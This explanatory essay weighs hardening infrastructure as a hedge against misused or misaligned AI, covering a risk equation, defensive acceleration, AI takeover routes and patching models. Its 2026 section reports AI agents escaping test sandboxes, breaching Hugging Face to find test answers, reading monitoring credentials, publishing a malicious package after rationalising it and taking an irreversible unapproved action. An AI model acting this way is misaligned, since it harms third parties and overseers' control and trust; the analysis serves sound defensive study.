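# Hardening infrastructure against cyberattack as a hedge against misaligned or misused AI

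## What is the proposal, and how would it reduce the risk from AI?

Hardening a computer system means making it harder to break into, or making a successful break-in do less damage. Companies and governments already do some of this to keep out thieves and spies. Some people who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence want far more of it, in hospitals, power grids, water works and ordinary phones, so that a dangerous AI could do less damage. They worry about misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI to cause harm, as when a criminal gang has one write its attack software. They also worry about misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not want.

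Suppose an AI attacks two water utilities of the same size. The careless one lets its engineers log in from home through a gateway. The gateway's maker announced a flaw in it last spring and published a fix the same day, but the utility never installed the fix. The AI identifies the gateway's version, finds a working attack for it online and gets into the office network within the hour. Nothing separates that network from the pump controls, so the AI then shuts off the pumps.

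The careful utility bought the same gateway and installed the fix, so the same attack fails. If the AI instead gets in with a clerk's stolen password, it can reach the billing records but not the pumps, because the office network isn't connected to them. If it did stop the pumps, staff could work the valves by hand while they restored the controllers from a clean copy. These defenses keep the town's water running even though the AI is as capable and hostile as it was in the other town.

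Something close to this happened in Mexico in January 2026, when an unidentified attacker got into the computers of a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey during a longer campaign against Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, a report by an industrial security firm that examined the intrusion, describes how the attacker relied on commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, for core parts of the work. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the American water sector's information-sharing body, adds that the attacker used AI to write and refine a 17,000-line script. The AI also identified an interface to the utility's industrial controls as a valuable target, although the attacker had not explicitly told it to look for one. It then recommended and ran a password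 spray, trying a few common passwords against many accounts, but none of them worked.

Smart Water Magazine reported that the utility's office network had meanwhile suffered what Dragos called a "significant compromise". The same attacker, using the same models, had therefore breached the office network but not the control systems. This is weak evidence for hardening, because a password spray is one of the crudest attacks, and a login page that withstands one may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

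### Flaws, exploits and three ways to harden a system

A flaw is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Security professionals call this a "vulnerability", but risk analysts use that word for something broader. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses one or more flaws. A patch is a software change that removes a flaw. It protects a system only once someone installs it, which the careless utility failed to do. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. Even a utility that installs every patch on the day it is released remains open to zero-days.

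The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. A water utility's attack surface includes its gateway, employees' inboxes, contractors' laptops and sensors in remote pumping stations that report over the mobile network. Some of these points lead to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. An attacker who controls these computers can do physical damage as well as steal data.

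One way to harden a system is to find its flaws, write patches and install them. Another is to design the system so that attacks fail even when flaws remain. A web browser, for example, runs each page's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the code cannot read the computer's other files. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, is also a design method, since it can rule out a whole kind of mistake in advance. A third way is to assume that some attacks will succeed and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, as the careful utility does with its separate networks, hand-operated valves and clean copies.

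### The risk equation

Why would any of this count as work on the danger from AI? The clearest answer comes from two machine-learning researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed a formula from general risk analysis and applied it to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is the source of danger, measured by how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which it can reach people and systems, and vulnerability is how much harm it does to those it reaches. For example, the owner of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from any town (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). An extended version divides the product of all three by the "ability to cope", which covers recovery afterwards.

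They call the equation notional and say that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction, so nobody should expect that halving one factor halves the risk. It is still a useful way to sort remedies. Here is how the factors look at the water utility:

| Factor | What it means here | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI that seeks to do harm, or a person who uses one to do harm | Developers train models that do not pursue harmful aims and do not help people who have them |
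| Exposure | Whether the attacker can reach the pump controls at all | The utility takes the controls off the internet |
| Vulnerability | How much damage follows once the attacker reaches them | The utility patches the controllers and restricts what any one login can do |
| Ability to cope | How fast the town gets its water back | Staff keep clean copies and practise running the pumps by hand |

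Alignment work belongs in the top row. Hendrycks, in a companion post with a co-author, describes alignment as reducing the hazards that arise when models pursue the wrong goals. Hardening belongs in the other three rows, which explains much of its appeal as a hedge, because alignment could succeed completely and still leave a person who wants to poison a town with a capable and obedient tool. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the same point about rogue actors, and add that a single malevolent one is enough. In *Systemic Safety*, a short chapter of his AI safety textbook, Hendrycks expects AI to make cyberattacks easier to launch, so that more people try. A patched gateway stops an attack whether it comes from a criminal or a misaligned AI, and the utility does not have to work out which it faces first.

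The factors also affect one another. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that removing flaws makes attacks harder, and that adversaries are then less likely to attack at all, which reduces the hazard. They are discussing flaws in machine-learning systems, but they take the idea from military and information-security practice and expect it to hold even against a hypothetical strong AI. This is plausible for human attackers, who may give up when an attack takes too much effort. It is much less clear whether added difficulty would deter an AI that can run thousands of attempts at once.

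If people lose control of a strong AI, the two researchers write, their ability to cope may be zero, and since an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, the extended equation makes the risk infinite. Taken literally, that makes every existential risk the same size, which doesn't help anyone choose among ways to reduce them. The sensible, more modest reading is that recovery plans are very useful when a town loses its water for a week, but useless after a catastrophe that nobody can undo. The risk of such a catastrophe has to be reduced beforehand, through the other factors in the equation.

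### Systemic safety and indirect causes

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide AI safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, monitoring research helps people notice them, and alignment research makes models less hazardous. They place cyber defence in the fourth area, systemic safety, which addresses risks that arise in the world around a model, such as malicious use or poor decisions by political leaders. Systemic safety research can reduce hazards, as well as exposure and vulnerability to them.

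The two researchers think research can reduce the risk from AI without being tied to a particular catastrophe, so the builder of a better malware detector need not name one it would have prevented. Older accident analysis looked for a "root cause" and traced a line from it to the failure. In complex systems, they argue, failures have many causes that feed back into one another, and an analyst who insists on a direct line will miss most of them. Research can therefore help by improving what they call "diffuse contributing factors", such as an organisation's safety culture, the cost of adding a safety feature, and the competitive pressure that leads teams to cut corners.

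They give three reasons for caring about cyber defence in particular:

1. Developers may keep strong AI on private computers. If those computers are insecure, somebody could copy a dangerous system out of them and spread it widely.
2. Hackers who break into an AI system could direct it to malicious ends.
3. Cyberattacks could take down power grids and other national infrastructure, and large automated attacks could bring on political turmoil and war between great powers. Countries in that position would have reason to build devastating weapons, AI weapons among them.

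None of these involves an AI taking over the world by hacking. The first two concern the security of AI systems themselves, which hardening a water utility would not improve. Only the third concerns infrastructure, and it would harm humanity through a long series of steps that includes war and an arms race. Each step is plausible, but the more steps there are, the less a given improvement in a power company's defences is likely to affect the outcome.

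Their recommendation is also narrower than hardening in general. They want researchers to apply machine learning to defensive tools such as threat detectors, and to avoid tools that attackers could easily repurpose, such as automated penetration testers, which search for ways into a system. In a rough scoring of importance, neglectedness and tractability, they give this work a total of eight marks, the same as honest AI and power aversion, two research problems they place under alignment.

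The appeal to diffuse factors justifies counting hardening as AI safety work, but by the same reasoning nearly anything that makes a society calmer or better run would count too. The argument also gives no way to tell a large contribution from a negligible one. Hendrycks and Mazeika think several kinds of work, including cyber defence, make weaponised AI less likely, but they write that none decisively solves the problem.

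### Defensive acceleration

The best-known version of the proposal comes from *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He wrote it as a contribution to a debate that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had started with a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but held that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. His alternative, d/acc (defensive acceleration), is to speed up the technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. The "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential.

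He credits the core of it to differential technology development, an older idea from the effective altruism movement, which is to promote protective technologies and discourage dangerous ones. His own emphasis is political. He says people can live freely without a strong protector where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, where mountains helped a loosely governed country survive. Likewise, he argues, a more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of individual hackers.

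*My techno-optimism* sorts defence into four kinds. Two concern the physical world, with sturdy infrastructure on the large scale and protection against disease on the small. The other two concern information. Buterin speaks of cyber defence when reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is, as when somebody breaks into a bank account, and of info defence when they cannot, as with misleading news. He concedes that computer security is in a terrible state but thinks it has made more progress than people recognise. His evidence is that anyone who could hack the owners' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. That is a real test of security, but the result does not carry over easily to a water utility, which has no fortune of its own at stake and runs equipment it bought years ago.

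In 2023 Buterin said that the four kinds of defence did not solve the problem of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected somebody to build such a system eventually, and thought that people with ordinary tools could not compete with it. He tentatively proposed that humans merge with their machines gradually, starting with brain-computer interfaces.

He discussed the essay with Rob Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, and then returned to the subject in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The objection that he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. Defensive technology is fine if the world has fifty years, they told him, but human-level AI may be three years off and superintelligence three years after that, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. His reply gave defence a much larger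 part than it had in 2023. If AI takes over the world, he asked, how would it do so? He listed three routes and set a defence against each:

- It hacks our computers, and cyber defence is the answer.
- It creates a super-plague, and the answer is biological defence, such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines.
- It persuades us to trust it, or to distrust one another, and the answer is info defence.

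In Buterin's list, hardening directly blocks one of the ways an AI could win, a role Hendrycks and Mazeika had not given it. Buterin does not argue that the list is complete.

He did accept part of the objection, and considered two measures for slowing AI down. One is legal liability for the damage an AI does, which in one version would fall on the owners of equipment that it takes over. The other is a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He calls both "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer does today in about five years. The time gained would therefore have to be used to build something lasting, and he proposes defensive technologies. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred complacent ones. For computers, he puts his hopes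 in formal verification, sandboxing and secure hardware, all of which he thinks are improving. Whether they would stop a superintelligence is a separate question, on which he later disagreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such an AI takes over.

Buterin adds that the defences must work without anybody assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". This requirement rules out giving a single trusted party control of the world's computers, even though that might look like the quickest way to secure them.

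For hardening to lower the risk from AI by a worthwhile amount, a good deal has to be true:

1. Some AI catastrophes have to depend on breaking into computers. If an AI or its user can get to the same end by persuasion, or with access that people hand over freely, better software leaves the danger where it was.
2. Defenders have to be able to remove flaws faster than attackers find them and programmers write new ones.
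3. AI has to help defenders at least as much as attackers, or else reach the defenders early enough to give them a useful head start.
4. The fixes have to reach the systems that matter most. A patch that nobody installs at the water utility protects nobody who drinks the water.
5. Good design has to make whole kinds of attack fail. If it can do this very widely, the argument survives even if defenders never catch up with individual flaws.
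6. The defences have to hold against an AI more capable than the people who run them. Hardening could still be worth having against criminals if they do not, but it would be a poor hedge against a misaligned superintelligence.
7. The risk removed has to justify the money and skilled people, who could otherwise work on making the AI itself less dangerous.

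## Which AI catastrophes depend on breaking into computers?

We can test whether a route to catastrophe depends on hacking by asking whether the AI or its user would still succeed if nobody could break into any computer. An AI could no longer black out a continent by attacking the grid's controls, but its chances of talking a president into a war would not change. Most routes fall between these two because a break-in is one of several steps, and the AI might accomplish that step another way.

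Here are the main routes, with the steps in the order in which they would have to succeed:

| Route | What has to succeed | What hardening would block |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling power, water, hospitals or banks | The attacker enters many operators' networks, reaches the controls or core records, does damage at many sites at once, and keeps staff from restoring service | The entry and the move to the controls; clean copies and manual working shorten the outage |
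| Stealing a dangerous model | The thief enters the developer's network, copies the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and finds computers to run them on | The entry and the copying |
| Gathering computing power or money | The AI takes over machines or accounts, keeps them without anyone noticing, and uses them for its plan | The takeover, though the AI could rent machines and earn money instead |
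| Launching nuclear weapons | The AI gains control of launch systems or deceives the people in command, and the weapons fly | Control of the launch systems, but not the deception |
| Seizing robots or drones | The AI gets into the systems that control them, commands many at once, and keeps the owners from switching them off | The entry |
| Releasing a pathogen | Somebody designs it, makes it in a laboratory, spreads it, and reaches the people who isolate themselves | A break-in at a laboratory or supplier, if the plan includes one |
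| Persuasion | The AI wins people's trust, and they act for it | Nothing |
| Authority that people hand over | People put an AI in charge of something important, come to depend on it, and cannot take it back | Nothing at the entry; strict limits on each login may contain the damage |
| Slow erosion of institutions | Many small harms weaken a society until some shock brings it down | Only the harms that start with a break-in |

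### Attacks on power, water, hospitals and banks

The most developed argument that a cyberattack could itself be the catastrophe concerns weapons that armed forces might build. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without anyone directing each step. They complain that writers on AI safety rarely explain how a misaligned AI would turn its aims into large-scale damage, and they offer an explanation that does not require a superintelligence.

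They start with Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of a cyberattack, which runs from the first research on a target to the final damage. They cite AI tools that already carry out six of the stages with little or no human help. When they wrote, AI tools were still weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access. They expect armed forces to design agents to target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening a rival's supplies is a strong form of coercion. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut it off from the network. In their hurry, rivals would field agents that they had not properly tested.

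On this account, the danger becomes global once an agent escapes its owners' control and copies itself. An armed drone that goes rogue runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software has no such limit. An agent could keep copies in many countries, or split one model across many machines, and rebuild whatever defenders removed, so nobody could be sure they had found every piece.

Most of the argument depends on this copying, and the evidence for it is thin. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model split across distant machines would run slowly and lose time synchronising its parts. They call these engineering hurdles and expect the technology to be a few years away, especially if rich states pursue it. They answer the objection that such an agent would be too noisy to stay hidden by noting that several large organisations failed to notice in time as hundreds of gigabytes left their networks. To the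 objection that AI agents are brittle, they reply that network traffic follows strict written rules, which makes it easier to interpret than a battlefield. Both are fair replies, but they only show that an agent might survive on badly monitored networks. Dubber and Lazar offer much less on how it would then cause mass deaths.

Their standard for a catastrophe is also well short of extinction. They take it from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near the bottom of his scale.

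No cyberattack on record comes close even to that. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms spread around the world in 2017 and together did more than $14 billion of damage, according to a figure cited by Dubber and Lazar. That was less than 0.02% of world economic output that year. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's worst-hit victims, rebuilt its network in about ten days.

Attacks on physical equipment have been rarer and shorter. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and staff restored it within about six hours by going to substations and working the switches by hand. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for roughly an hour. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state, has caused no known outage. American agencies said in February 2024 that it had broken into energy and water companies,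 among others, and had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

Several things kept these incidents from becoming disasters on the scale of the tsunami. NotPetya destroyed data, which victims could restore if they had copies. In Ukraine, operators could still run the equipment by hand. The state behind Volt Typhoon had reason to wait, since wrecking another country's water supply invites retaliation. Utilities also run different equipment, so an attack that works on one often needs more work before it succeeds on the next, and that takes up the time of the few skilled attackers.

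AI could weaken several of these limits. If an AI agent can do the work of a skilled attacker, a group that once had ten attackers could have thousands, and could prepare attacks on hundreds of utilities before launching any of them. The threat of retaliation may not restrain a misaligned AI or a terrorist group that uses AI, because neither has cities to lose. An agent that stayed in the networks could also attack again as soon as staff restored service, which the hackers in Ukraine did not do.

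The opposing argument is that physical workarounds have always limited the damage more than the difficulty of breaking in has. Volt Typhoon's years of access show that determined attackers could already get in. Engineers can respond by disconnecting a controller, running a pump by hand or bringing in a generator, and faster hacking does not take those options away. A misaligned AI also needs electricity, so it would be foolish to black out the grid that powers it unless it had its own supply and some means of maintaining it. An attack on the grid is therefore a more natural plan for an army or a terrorist than for an AI acting alone.

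Repairs can be slow, however. A utility that loses several large transformers may wait a year or more for new ones, and many people would die if a region went without power or clean water for months. A group with a capable AI could plausibly carry out the worst cyberattack in history by a wide margin, but to cause a global catastrophe it would have to prevent repairs for months in many countries at once. The ability to recover from such an attack therefore probably matters more than keeping attackers out. Dubber and Lazar recommend much the same measures as the careful water utility took (separate networks, manual controls and offline copies), plus non-digital records and signalling systems. They acknowledge that little of this advice is new.

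### Break-ins as one step in a longer plan

In 2025, RAND, an American research institute, published a study of whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

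Nuclear weapons did not meet the standard, because the team expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Pathogens were more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality near 100 per cent, though the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, and that is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year.

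Scientific American gives the four things that an AI would need in any of these scenarios. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if even one were missing:

1. It has to set itself the objective of causing extinction.
2. It has to gain control of the key physical systems, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the plants that make the chemicals.
3. It has to persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
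4. It has to carry on without people to support it, because finishing the job takes further action after society starts to collapse.

Hardening mainly affects whether an AI can control physical systems. Since the AI needs all four capabilities, denying it that control would be enough to prevent extinction, and this is the study's best argument for hardening. But an AI could gain control without breaking in. The full study counted two dangers involving nuclear weapons as serious. An AI could gain unauthorised control of the systems, or it could deceive the people who have the authority to use them. Better software would help prevent unauthorised control but do little about deception. People could also give an AI access themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's finding that AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed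 it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and granted it the power to make decisions.

The pathogen and climate scenarios depend on hacking even less. A person with a laboratory and an obedient AI would not have to hack anything to make a pathogen. An AI with no laboratory might hack into one, or might pay a contractor who didn't ask what the work was for. An AI would need factories, raw materials and workers over a long period to make hundreds of megatons of a greenhouse gas, and would have to evade international monitoring throughout. Hacking a few monitoring stations might help hide the gas, but an AI that already had the factories would have solved most of its problem without hacking.

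RAND deliberately chose a very strict standard, extinction. This excludes takeover, where an AI gains lasting control over people without killing them all. Conquerors have seldom needed to kill a whole population to rule it, because they could show that resistance was hopeless. The standard also excludes a nuclear exchange that leaves some survivors, though preventing one would still be a reason to secure launch systems. RAND's result is therefore good evidence that extinction is difficult to cause, but it doesn't measure how much harm hardening could prevent.

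RAND has also studied a less final disaster, in a "robot insurgency" exercise where participants responded to an AI that controlled robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that participants prioritized three capabilities: rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The interest in infrastructure is unsurprising, since the scenario involved losing water and power. But the exercise began with the AI already in control, so it is no evidence of how easily an AI could gain that control.

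When hacking is one step in a route to catastrophe, how much defence can help depends largely on whether the attacker needs one particular computer or can use any. An attacker who wants to launch a country's missiles has to break into that country's launch systems, and one who wants a particular company's best model has to break into that company. Defenders can spend heavily on a few such targets and may block the route altogether. Two of the reasons Hendrycks and Mazeika gave for cyber defence, the theft and hijacking of strong AI, fall into this category, which suggests that the developers' own computers are a good place to start.

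An AI trying to get computing power or money has a much easier task, because it can break into any company's idle servers or anyone's bank account. Hardening would have to reach nearly every computer owner to prevent this, and even then the AI could do paid work and rent the computers it needed. A stolen model also needs computers to run on, but the thief may already own some. General security improvements make such plans slower and more expensive and give people more chances to notice them, but they are unlikely to stop a patient attacker who can use anyone's machines.

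### Routes that need no break-in

Persuasion is the simplest route to catastrophe that doesn't require breaking into computers. An AI that convinces an official, a general or a large part of the public to do what it wants can use their access instead of stealing it. Computer security helps a little, for instance by making it harder to send a message from somebody else's account, but it wouldn't block an honest-looking argument sent from the AI's own account.

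People also hand authority to AI systems because the systems are useful. A government might let an AI run its tax office, and a bank might let one make its loans. Dubber and Lazar mention an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that as AI does more of the work, the economy and the state come to rely less on people, who then lose the influence that came with being needed. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment", and it doesn't involve a security flaw or an exploit. The part of hardening that might help is giving each login only the access its job requires, since an AI that can approve loans but cannot alter the bank's records has less to misuse. This works only while the people in charge want to keep the limits.

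In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes sudden disasters from slow ones. She argues that most writing on the subject concerns "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or leaves humanity unable to recover. In her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, none of them close to an existential catastrophe, weaken a society's political and economic systems over time. Eventually a triggering event that would have done limited damage to a healthier society causes an irreversible collapse.

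She sorts the smaller harms into seven groups, including manipulation, misinformation, discrimination, surveillance, and environmental and economic damage. Cyberattacks are one item under malicious use, and leaks of sensitive data have their own group. By that list, hardening would address a small part of the problem. But the accumulative view gives more reason to prevent smaller attacks. On that view, an attack on a hospital adds to existential risk even if the hospital recovers in a week, whereas on the decisive view it counts for almost nothing unless it leads to something much larger.

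The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify how much damage a society can absorb before it becomes fragile, so we can't use her account to judge whether a given attack moved the world noticeably closer to collapse. Many countries have also survived wars and depressions far worse than any cyberattack so far. Her argument adds to the already good reasons for protecting hospitals, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between hospital security and, for example, work on misinformation.

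### What AI agents did on real systems in 2026

Until recently, people could only speculate about what an AI would do if it gained access to other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had done this during tests. The detailed accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases describe how the agents got in and what they did next. They mention no injuries or infrastructure failures.

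Over a weekend in July, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an AI agent system carried out from beginning to end. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models behind the attack were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

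OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws by itself. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. They reached the internet partly through a zero-day in another company's software that OpenAI ran internally, according to Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026). They then attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

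According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI used to watch for intruders. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, which many other organisations download and run.

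Installing patches would not have kept the agents from leaving the test environment, since the flaw they exploited was a zero-day. Closer attention might have stopped them. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these early signals could have led to a quicker response.

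Other failures were more familiar. The agents got computing power from a customer of Modal, a company that rents it out. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had left its service open to anyone on the internet, according to a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog. Requiring a login would have blocked that access. Inside OpenAI, the agents took over a Linux machine through a flaw that had recently become public, so installing a patch quickly, if one was available, would probably have stopped that step.

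Hugging Face's own case is less clear, because the company has not said whether anyone knew beforehand of the two weaknesses that the agents exploited. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that used these weaknesses in the company's data processing, and then collected credentials that opened other parts of the network. Even if nobody knew of the weaknesses, isolating the machines that handle strangers' files more tightly and keeping fewer useful credentials within their reach would have limited the damage. The company has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

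Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The incidents at Anthropic involved less skill. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

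In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In a different test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, rather than complex flaws. Ordinary security would very likely have stopped both intrusions. The scan also shows how an attacker with no particular victim in mind can exploit the least careful of thousands of organisations.

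In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a piece of software that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious version and published it in a real public registry. To open an account there, it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, all of which failed, and then found a free email provider that did not require one. The registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. It could not have done so if the machine had held no useful credentials.

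Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face, which runs its own AI-assisted detection, noticed the intrusion into its systems within days. If the agents had tried to stay hidden and wait, like Volt Typhoon, the victims in the Anthropic cases might still not know about them.

The three Claude models also behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning and kept attacking. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation after all. The research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Still, the research model stopped for reasons unrelated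 to its victim's defences, which had already failed, so in terms of the risk equation, the attack ended because the hazard changed.

Somebody had given each of these agents a task, and they broke into systems because that seemed to help. None was trying to cause a catastrophe. In August ASD (2026) described a milder case, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. OpenAI's training may have encouraged such behaviour. Axios reports that some models received rewards after exploiting parts of their environment to complete a task.

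Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would still have to improve greatly before humans could lose control of it, including long-term planning, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. It cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but that report came out in February, before the summer's breaches. The breaches bear most directly on access to real-world systems, which the agents gained repeatedly, even at organisations with considerable computing expertise. However, the systems they entered were research platforms, company databases and cloud accounts. In the one case so far in which an attacker's AI tried to get into a water utility's controls, in Monterrey, it failed.

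## Can defenders run software out of exploitable flaws?

Even if OpenAI had patched the Linux machine that its agents took over in July 2026, the agents might have found another way in. The number of remaining flaws determines whether a patch stops attackers or only delays them while they look for another flaw.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, asked in The Atlantic in 2014 whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Geer (2015) explained in *The Undiscovered* that the answer matters because fixing one of six flaws in a program noticeably reduces an attacker's supply, while fixing one of six thousand makes no detectable difference and wastes the effort.

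In 2014 Dan Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, proposed that the American government offer ten times any competing bid for every flaw on the market, then publish them all. Software makers could then fix the flaws, which would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. The plan would work only if the supply could run low, and Geer thought flaws were fairly scarce. Schneier thought they were plentiful but "not uniformly distributed", so removing the easy ones greatly improves a program. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), which quotes both men, argues that any modern software in use always has more flaws to discover.

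These positions conflict less than they seem to. A program might have thousands of flaws, of which a criminal could find only five in a month. A commenter on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) pointed out that how hard flaws are to find depends on the tools of the day. Flaws in the same program can therefore be sparse for one attacker and dense for another with better tools.

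Geer wanted to measure the density of flaws with methods such as capture-recapture, which biologists use to count frogs in a pond. A biologist marks the frogs in a first catch, releases them, and counts the marked frogs in a second catch. If the first catch has 41 frogs and the second has 62, of which six are marked, the pond holds roughly 377. For software, two teams would search the same program separately and compare the flaws they found. A small overlap would suggest that many flaws remain.

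The other method, "removal-capture", estimates the population from how quickly the catch shrinks when the hunter keeps the frogs. Catches of 78 and then 57 imply that the pond started with about 78² ÷ (78 − 57), or 290 frogs. Since a patch removes a flaw, Geer suggested treating a program's patches as the catch. If patches kept coming at a steady rate for years, the flaws might be too dense to deplete.

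Both methods work badly when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Two teams that both find the easy ones will overlap heavily and underestimate how many flaws remain. Geer knew this, and added that the most skilled flaw-hunters don't share their results. Another of Schneier's readers had a different explanation for a steady flow of patches. In his experience, nearly all patches fixed newly released code, so the old code might be running out of flaws while programmers kept adding new ones.

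### A simple model of patching

Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender fixes each one with probability *d*, independently of the attacker. The attacker can use a given flaw only if he finds it and the defender hasn't fixed it, which has probability *a*(1 − *d*). The chance that he has at least one usable flaw is therefore:

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*

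Here are some results with *a* = 0.3. The numbers are only illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

| Flaws in the system | Share the defender fixes | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 3 | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1,000 | None | 300 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% |

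Fixing 90% of the flaws greatly reduces the chance of a break-in in the small system but barely changes it in the large one, where the defender has to fix 99.9% to get the same protection. The chance of a break-in depends on how many flaws remain within the attacker's reach, and fixing 90% of a thousand flaws still leaves a hundred. Even if the defender fixes 990 of them, the chance of a break-in is still 95%.

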